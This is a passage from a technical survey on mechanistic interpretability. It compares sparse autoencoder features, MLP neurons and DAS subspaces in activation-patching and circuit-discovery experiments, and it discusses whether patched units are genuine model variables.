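MIB used existing SAEs, so its results could be specific to those SAEs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and compared over 200 SAEs of seven types, using the same data for each. Their version of RAVEL covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. For each SAE, they trained a mask on 7,000 examples and tested it on 3,000 others, patching at the last token of the name.

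Training a rotation and a mask together gave a disentangle score of 0.87, which served as a ceiling. This training ran for ten passes through the data, versus two for the SAE masks, because it had many more parameters to fit.

The type of dictionary made a clear difference. Among SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than some others. Scores tended to be higher when more than 400 features were active at once, above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse dictionaries have to combine several concepts in one feature, which makes the concepts harder to separate.

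*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a more recent score on the same test. SAEs trained on middle-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, rescaled to have equal variance in all directions, averaged 0.72 over five seeds, with a cause score of 0.70 and an isolation score of 0.74. This is 0.15 below the supervised ceiling, but these SAEs had only a tenth of the training data that Karvonen and colleagues used, so the gap may overstate how far SAEs in general fall short.

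*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the test's default entities and prompts are specific to Gemma-2-2B, and that some of its component scores vary more than others when the evaluation uses a new random seed.

### How fair are the comparisons?

DAS has an advantage because it is trained to optimize exactly what the test measures. Both Mueller et al. and Chaudhary and Geiger therefore treat it as an upper reference for unsupervised units. A gap between DAS and an SAE shows that the SAE's features don't align well with this variable, but the SAE may still be a good general-purpose description of the activations.

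This defence doesn't explain why SAE features also score below coordinates. The masks for both used the same expected answers, and neither set of units came from training on the task. If SAE features matched the model's variables better than coordinates do, it should have been easier to find a good mask over them. MIB's comparison of SAEs with coordinates is therefore stronger evidence against current SAEs than its comparison of SAEs with DAS.

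Even so, that comparison depends on how each study handles the reconstruction error. MIB keeps the base run's error, whereas Chaudhary and Geiger drop it, as do Karvonen and colleagues, who found that keeping it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. The base error probably still contains information about the base city, which counteracts the patch. Coordinate patches have no such error, so SAEs could score somewhat lower because their reconstruction is incomplete, even if their features are well chosen.

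### How far a high score reaches

A high score means that copying the selected units is enough to transfer the variable on the tested inputs while leaving the tested alternatives mostly unchanged. The units may still carry facts that the test doesn't cover. In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, a "country" subspace could also change a city's language without lowering its score.

A supervised method can sometimes score well on an evaluation without isolating the variable. Sun and colleagues note that HyperDAS's second network could check whether the prompt asks about the targeted fact, then patch an effective location if it does and nothing if it doesn't. HyperDAS would then earn high cause and isolation scores without finding a subspace for the fact. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the part of the base prompt that specifies the question.

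The training can also make a variable look more available than it is, as in the misleading subspaces described earlier. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared accuracies on tasks where the expected answer is the source run's answer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 sites inside their models. At 8,800 of these, its accuracy was also significantly higher, with a median of 0.33 against 0.16. At 322 sites both accuracies were perfect, so they didn't show the difference in effect. On the MIB and RAVEL pairs, doing better than copying the whole vector isn't suspicious in itself, because doing that fails there by carrying over too much.

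They also re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks on which DAS had scored a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The released code had swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected this, the scores for probes and simple differences between class averages rose close to those for whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still scored higher. Part of DAS's published lead over simpler directions therefore came from a coding error, and its remaining lead over whole-state patching came mostly from its training objective.

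Low scores are ambiguous too. The city test assumes that a model stores a city's country and continent separately, but a model could compute the continent from the country. Changing Toronto's country to Japan would then correctly change its continent to Asia, and the test would count that as a failure of isolation. The high DAS scores in GPT-2 small make this unlikely at the city's token in that model's early layers. Where every method scores poorly, as with the carry variable in Gemma-2, the problem may be the hypothesised variable rather than the units.

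## Which units give the smallest faithful circuit?

On the few tasks where researchers have compared them, faithful circuits made of MLP neurons are about as small as those made of SAE features and far smaller than those made of layer-output coordinates. To find a circuit, a researcher starts with only a behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", rather than a known variable to isolate, and searches for a small set of units that is enough to produce that behaviour.

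### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, researchers usually run the model with every unit outside C fixed at its average value over a dataset. This is called mean ablation. Unlike activation patching, mean ablation doesn't take the replacement from a particular source run, so it may set a unit to a value that the unit never takes.

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define

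faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the value for the intact model, m(C) is the value when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) is the value when every unit is ablated. Completeness tests the opposite case, in which the circuit is ablated and everything else is intact:

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.) Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If it is 4.2 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.1.

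*Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablated units were mostly suppressing the answer. Since m is an average, a circuit can also score 1 by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness both to find the units that help the model do a task and to find all the units that affect the task, including harmful ones. MIB therefore has a score for each purpose. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and 1, where lower is better. Both are calculated over circuits of many sizes, so a method's score doesn't depend on a single, arbitrarily chosen size.

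### Ranking units with gradients

Finding the most important units by patching would take a separate run for each one, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation, and the gradient ∂m/∂a is how fast m changes with a in the base run. Computing the estimates takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. The researcher then keeps the units with the largest estimates.

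The estimate is exact if m is linear in a, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0 in the base run and a = 3 in the source run. Patching a raises m from 0 to 2. But the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 2. The method needs one backward pass per step, and researchers often use ten.

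Both methods score units one at a time, so they can miss units that compensate for each other. The circuits they find may therefore not be the smallest possible, and a comparison between kinds of unit also depends on how well the ranking works for each kind.

### Features against "neurons"

Marks and colleagues compared SAE features with what they call neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on subject–verb agreement. For instance, the base prompt might be "The teacher" and the source prompt "The teachers", with m measuring the model's preference between "is" and "are". Some prompts were harder because other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

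In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks et al. trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and ranked the units with integrated gradients. Fewer than 100 nodes of the SAE circuits accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 "neurons" to account for half. Ablating a few SAE nodes eliminated the model's performance, whereas hundreds of "neurons" had to be ablated to do the same.

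These "neurons" are residual coordinates, as in MIB, because the comparison replaced the SAE features with the coordinates of the same vectors. The experiment didn't test MLP hidden units.

The SAE circuits also relied on error nodes. Each error node contains the whole reconstruction error at one place, a vector with hundreds of entries, but counts as one node. Marks and colleagues say error nodes can't be compared fairly with neurons, and they also tested the circuits without them. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, because they set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable.

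### Moving to the other side of the down-projection

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with actual MLP neurons. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the same four agreement tasks, with 300 prompt pairs per task to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

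With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates at similar faithfulness and completeness, but still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

This comparison isolates the choice of measurement site, because only the linear map W₂ separates the two sites. Fixing all the hidden activations at their means produces the mean MLP output, so m(∅) is the same at both sites. m(M) is also the same. The sites differ only in how their units divide up what the MLP does.

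Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because the nonlinearity makes them a privileged basis. The down-projection also helps to explain the gap, because it lets a single neuron write to all 4,096 output coordinates. Transferring that neuron's effect can then take thousands of coordinates, as with the evenly spread variable described earlier.

The highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the network. A circuit of neurons may therefore reveal more about the earlier steps of the computation.

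Circuit sizes are harder to compare between MLP units and the residual stream, because ablating MLP units leaves attention running. A circuit of MLP neurons can therefore rely on the attention heads without including them, while ablating the residual stream leaves no such path around the ablated units.

### Replacing integrated gradients with RelP

The second change was to the ranking method. RelP, short for relevance patching, multiplies the difference between the two runs by a slope from a simplified version of the model. The simplified model gives the same output on the base prompt but treats several nonlinear parts as constants:

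- The scale that normalisation divides by stays fixed, as do the attention weights.
- SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs, is x multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP fixes that number at its value in the base run.
- Where the MLP multiplies a gate by a value, RelP halves the gradient through each.

SiLU shows why this can help. At x = −1.28, SiLU(x) is −0.28, but its gradient is almost exactly zero because the curve is at its lowest point. Attribution patching would therefore assign almost no effect to anything that acts through this neuron. RelP replaces the gradient with the slope −0.28/−1.28, or 0.22.

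The halving prevents double counting. If the gate is 2 and the value is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 2 for the value, a total of 12. Halving both brings the total back to 6.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with actual patching on the indirect-object task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over each output vector, so these correlations are evidence about whole MLP outputs rather than single neurons.

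With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features. RelP also improved the circuits made of MLP output coordinates and slightly improved those made of SAE features for MLP outputs, but it didn't help with SAE features for the residual stream. So the site explains the hundredfold difference between neurons and output coordinates, and the ranking method explains the smaller difference between neurons and SAE features.

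Errors in RelP's approximation can't have inflated these scores, because Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model. A bad ranking would only have made the circuits worse. But RelP isn't always better than simpler methods. On MIB's circuit test for Llama 3.1, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs, its average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08, the same as a version of plain attribution patching.

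The main result held in several variations. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP output coordinates when Arora and colleagues ranked the units without source prompts, and when they set ablated units to zero instead of to their means. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference in circuit size was again about a hundredfold, and neurons were competitive with SAE features even when the SAEs had 65,000 features. Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar.

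### How similar are the circuits?

The comparison slightly favored SAEs, because Arora and colleagues allowed SAE circuits to include error nodes, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. Neurons matched the SAE circuits without this help. Neuron circuits also need no separately trained network, so they have no reconstruction error.

The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the number of different neurons can be smaller. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 appeared at three positions. Neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers, and some responded to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons at the last word before the verb were mostly in late layers and responded to things like pronouns and forms of "be".

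Subject-verb agreement is also an easy test, because the sentences follow templates and the model only has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A behaviour that depends on many facts at once could need far more neurons, and SAE features might then have an advantage that wouldn't show up on these tasks.

Some learned features are nearly the same units as neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features whose reading and writing directions both matched those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In late layers, these features accounted for over half of all feature activations. They also accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model and tended to reappear when Piotrowski repeated the training. The other features varied more between runs and had changed less from their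 random starting values.

The dictionary's training target also matters. *Sparse Transformer* tests this in a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known neuron vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors better than SAEs trained on the MLP's output alone, with a 53 per cent higher average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to study this kind of question in a different model. They found that that model first identifies the state and then its capital.

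For the neuron version, Arora and colleagues added up the five highest logits and kept every neuron with a RelP score of at least 0.5 per cent of the total. They had already excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many positions. This left 257 neurons, each with an automatically written description of what it responds to. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

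| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if those neurons represent the state. Scaling every group except "state" changed the top answer. Scaling "state" may still have changed the probabilities, or the rest of the network may have had enough information about the question without it.

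Changing the activation of just one of the "say a capital" neurons, in layer 23, to between zero and twice its normal value could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases across a dataset of 50 similar questions. For Dallas, the answer would be "Texas" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model finds the state and its capital in separate steps, and that a single neuron can strongly influence the second step.

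The evidence for the whole six-part explanation is weaker. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, leaving 234 unexplained. They also chose a separate scaling factor for each group, and multiplying an activation by −4 can produce values that never occur naturally. Scaling the "Texas" neurons shows that they matter to the answer. Copying their values from a question about a city in another state would better test whether they encode the state's identity.

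A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automated much of the manual work. It grouped neurons that responded to the same input words and had similar effects on the possible answers, and a language model then described each group. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups, 64.

The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Most groups had little effect on the top answers when zeroed individually. Hand selection alone therefore does not explain the result, but ablating one group at a time does not confirm a clear role for much of the circuit.

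### Neurons in addition

Arora and colleagues tested more systematically whether neurons correspond to variables by giving the same Llama model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose RelP scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron whose score separated sums ending in that digit from the others with an accuracy of at least 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. For sums ending in 1, the best neuron reached 0.999.

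With so many neurons to search, some might match a pattern by chance. To check this, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the answer by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no simple relation to the last digit, the accuracies stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be chance matches.

But these neurons don't correspond one to one with digits, since most digits had several high-scoring neurons and some neurons scored high for more than one digit. One neuron for sums ending in 7 was automatically described as responding to years in texts about US presidents and history. A neuron can thus track a variable almost perfectly within one task and do something else in other text, so patching it on ordinary prompts could change more than the last digit of a sum.

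### Few neurons, many links

A complete circuit also includes the links between its units. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the agreement tasks and needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. A circuit with few neurons can still be too complicated for a person to follow.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied how many earlier units each neuron depends on, using ordinary text instead of a particular task. Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is also a sum, with one term for each earlier unit:

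input = Σ c_s(w·u_s)/Z + b

Here c_s is the activation of an earlier neuron or attention dimension, u_s is the direction it writes along, w is the direction the later neuron reads along, and Z is the normalisation scale. Knittel and Pfister ranked the earlier units by how much their terms vary:

relevance = (w·u_s)² × variance of (c_s/Z)

In most layers of the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the highest-ranked 5 per cent of earlier units were enough to predict whether a neuron would be active, with an accuracy score above 0.9, when the other units were set to their means. Doing this for every neuron in every layer at once barely changed the model's ability to predict text at moderate levels of sparsity. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, choosing units separately for each neuron lost its clear advantage over one shared ranking when around 5 to 10 per cent of units were kept. In the other models,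 this happened at higher percentages.

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention dimensions, so keeping 5 per cent of its links still leaves over 2,000. Far fewer matter on any one input, since most neurons are inactive at a given time. Knittel and Pfister tested only whether the links they kept were sufficient, so other links might have worked equally well.

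### Training a model to have small circuits

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost every residual coordinate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each optimiser step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

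Rotating the residual stream of a weight-sparse model, and adjusting its weights to match, would leave its output unchanged but make most of its zero weights nonzero. Training under the sparsity constraint therefore favours storing a concept in a few residual coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target when everything outside it was mean-ablated. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many links as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes directly from the sparsity constraint, because most pairs of units in a sparse model have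 no link to count.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine links, counting each place where a unit reads from or writes to a residual channel as a node. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
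3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 links in total, nine of which the circuit uses. Other circuits were messier, and some units responded to several concepts. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that seemed simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each.

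Gao and colleagues put the circuit for nested lists to a more demanding test by using it to predict a new error. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the earlier text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence for an explanation than high faithfulness on the prompts used to find the circuit.

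Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. Larger sparse models had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that convert activations between the two. In a small test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and converted the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This change to one coordinate in the sparse model could correspond to a change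 in many coordinates of the ordinary model.

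## What would show that a patched unit is one of the model's own variables?

No single patch can show this, because researchers use "the model's own variable" in at least four senses. They may mean a unit that

- changes the output as a hypothesis predicts when someone patches it,
- belongs to the shortest description that still reproduces the model's behaviour,
- appears again in models trained from other seeds or with other architectures, or
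- passes information to later parts of the model when it runs normally.

A successful patch is direct evidence only that the output changes as predicted.

### A patch that works on an unused variable

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a case in which a patch has the predicted effect although the model never uses the variable. Their example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. Even so, a patch can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is "is" or "are".

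Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Let n be a number elsewhere in the same layer that makes the model output "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The base prompt is about a man and the source prompt about a woman, so (g, n) is (−1, −1) in the base run and (1, −1) in the source run. Patching g alone gives (1, −1), and the verb is still "is".

A patch can also have separate reading and writing directions, like the one for overlapping features. Suppose it reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 2). If the source is a woman, the patch adds (2, 4) and produces (1, 3), so the verb becomes "are". If the source is another man, the patch adds nothing and the verb stays "is". On masculine base prompts, the patch therefore gets a perfect score for the hypothesis that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. That hypothesis is false, because the unpatched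 model also writes "is" for one woman.

An ordinary direction patch along (1, 1)/√2 adds only (1, 1) here and reaches (0, 0), which is on the boundary between the two verbs. But if g were −2 and 2, the same patch would reach (0, 1) and produce "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always connect two such directions if one separates the inputs cleanly enough and the other controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

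This differs from the disconnected and dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, because the model may normally use both directions for unrelated purposes. The row-space test can therefore miss the problem, and the patched activation may look natural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained such a patch for the invented gender rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions. The patch strongly affected the verb, while a rotation alone had less effect. The same kind of map worked on the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B.

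Removing the two dimensions tested whether Llama needed them for addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing two random dimensions gave 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. The model therefore hardly depends on the two dimensions, although the drop is slightly outside the random range and other components may have compensated for the removal.

They also moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output, which let them compare where the output changes with where natural inputs lie. For both the gender rule and the carry, the inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

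Recurrence across models also need not coincide with the other senses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models solve a task in the same way without first working out how either does it. They alter components outside each model's circuit to create variants, then check whether the similarity of the variants' activations distinguishes one model from the other. On the indirect-object task, agreement averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Their similarity measure allows any linear transformation, so two models can agree, and a computation can recur across them, even if they have no coordinate or unit in common.

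### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the usual tests in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and its task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

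They first found 85 circuits that each solved the task when everything else was deleted. They then assigned a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each unit in ways that matched its activations. There were an average of about 536 such assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that matched the algorithms' variables under patching. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network, so perfect accuracy did not single out one algorithm or one location.

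The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

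These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different. XOR also has only four input combinations, so there are few cases where the explanations could predict different results. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, but no one has shown that these would rule out all but one explanation.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

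Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if any reversible function φ can replace the rotation in DAS. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors in every layer.
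3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result is possible because φ can work like a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its input, so we can construct φ such that a mixture of entries from two inputs maps back to an activation vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The patch succeeds because of how we built φ, regardless of what the network normally computes.

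Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such functions using reversible neural networks. On the indirect-object task, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the hierarchical equality network, they used nonlinear maps to find the two equality results in the third hidden layer, where DAS had scored near chance.

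However, accuracy on the indirect-object task was low when the training and test prompts used different names. The nonlinear map had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than the order of names in general. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

### What a restriction to rotations assumes

Success with a rotation is more informative than success with a more flexible map, because a rotation can fail. In Pythia-410M, a large nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began, while the scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. A rotated patch also can't move an activation further than the distance between the base and source vectors, whereas a general linear map can amplify a small difference.

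This method assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, partly justify this by arguing that later parts of a network can probably use information easily if a linear map can extract it. But they also describe small recurrent networks that store a list by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. No rotation would separate those variables. They knew of no such case in a pretrained language model, while Sutter, Minder and colleagues see growing evidence that some concepts have nonlinear representations.

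Patching scores can't show whether it is right to allow only rotations. The nonlinear maps include the rotations, so with enough training they should score at least as well. A researcher therefore needs some other reason to believe a variable is linear.

### Can several explanations be right?

One reply is that there may be no single correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. The data may be too limited to choose between them, and then it helps to restrict which explanations are allowed. Or the network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, so that more than one explanation describes something real. Telling those pathways apart requires more targeted interventions.

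Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that the available interventions limit what we can learn. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Evidence may therefore narrow the possible explanations to a group but not to a single one. For instance, DAS can identify a subspace of several dimensions but not the individual axes within it, so the claim should be about the subspace.

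Another reply, from Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps us predict or control the model. But an explanation that helps with control may not help with prediction. The gender patch gives good control over the verb, yet the hypothesis behind it makes wrong predictions about the unpatched model. Those errors should matter to anyone who wants to know how the model chooses verbs, though they may not matter if the goal is only to change the verb.

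Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network can implement any algorithm that some map aligns with it, but they say a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. A child who uses a general idea of sameness should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. Failure would mean that the proposed variable was narrower than "same".

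They also adopt three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. The last condition suggests a test on the model's natural mistakes. If a unit represents the subject's grammatical number, then some agreement errors should occur when the unit has the wrong value, and correcting the value should correct the verb.

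### Stating the assumptions

A patching experiment supports a claim about a mechanism only if further assumptions hold. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the chosen parts include all the relevant pathways, the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They want researchers to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what strategy supports it. Researchers should then list the assumptions in the main text, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

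Lin and Liu found no section dedicated to such assumptions in the ten papers they reviewed. They judged that five of the papers treated a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately justifying that step, and that three more did so with caveats. None of the ten included a test that could have refuted its assumptions.

In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again recorded no section dedicated to assumptions, and they counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full texts had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The ten-paper audit examined the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers by hand,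 so neither audit gives a reliable rate for the field.

Researchers who propose requiring papers to include a section on their assumptions anticipate the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. The requirement is most useful if each assumption comes with an experiment that could show it to be false.

### Checks and what they rule out

| Check | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Search for the best units again in randomly rotated bases | The search finds a few strong units in any basis |
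| Add random vectors of the same length as the patch | Any change of that size affects the answer |
| Repeat the whole procedure in an untrained model | The method produces the effect without a learned mechanism |
| Use inputs that played no part in choosing the unit | The unit works only on the examples used to find it |
| Patch between runs that agree on the variable, and measure other behaviour | The unit also carries something else |
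| Trace which later parts respond, and intervene on them in ordinary runs | The patch uses a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for this |
| Look for the variable with other kinds of units | The finding depends on one basis or dictionary |

The rotation check works for units fixed in advance, such as neurons and residual coordinates, but not for DAS, which can find the same subspace from any starting basis.

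Patches along random directions need to be matched in size to the patch being tested. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary patch along a random direction typically moves the activation by only 1/64 of the distance between the two runs, so it would usually have little effect simply because it is small. A stricter comparison uses differences between natural runs that agree on the variable, scaled to the same length, because these are more like the changes that normally occur in the model.

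An untrained model can also give surprisingly good results. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" reports that a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. Randomising only some layers gives a narrower control, like the random MLP that Makelov and colleagues used. In either case, the researcher has to repeat the search for the unit, since a direction learned in the trained model would be arbitrary in the randomised one.

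Off-target effects need to be measured separately. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) found in a small artificial model that an intervention could improve control of the intended state while moving an unrelated state more. Erramilli also recommends predicting the results of interventions that weren't used to fit the explanation. Good predictions make the chosen units useful, but Erramilli notes that they don't show that the model organises its computation around those units.

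Agreement between different kinds of units is stronger evidence when the methods used to find them have as little in common as possible. Two SAEs trained on the same activations could share a bias, and features can vary with the training seed anyway. It would be better evidence if a neuron, an SAE feature and a DAS direction all wrote similar vectors. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the model may store two copies of the variable.

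### One patch, all seven checks

Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. Copying the neuron's value from a run on "The keys" into a run on "The key" changes the predicted next word from "is" to "are", and similar patches succeed in 60 per cent of prompt pairs (an invented figure).

In each of 100 randomly rotated bases, patching the best unit makes "are" overtake "is" in at most 4 per cent of pairs. Adding random vectors of the same length where the neuron writes to the residual stream does so in 1 per cent, and patching the best neuron in an untrained copy of the model does so in 2 per cent. The effect therefore depends on this neuron and on what the model learned.

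The patch succeeds in 58 per cent of pairs with new nouns that form their plural with "s", but in only 5 per cent of pairs with irregular plurals such as "mice". The researcher then patches from "The glass" into "The key". Both nouns are singular, so the verb should not change, but it becomes "are" in 40 per cent of such pairs. The neuron seems to respond to a final "s" rather than to grammatical number.

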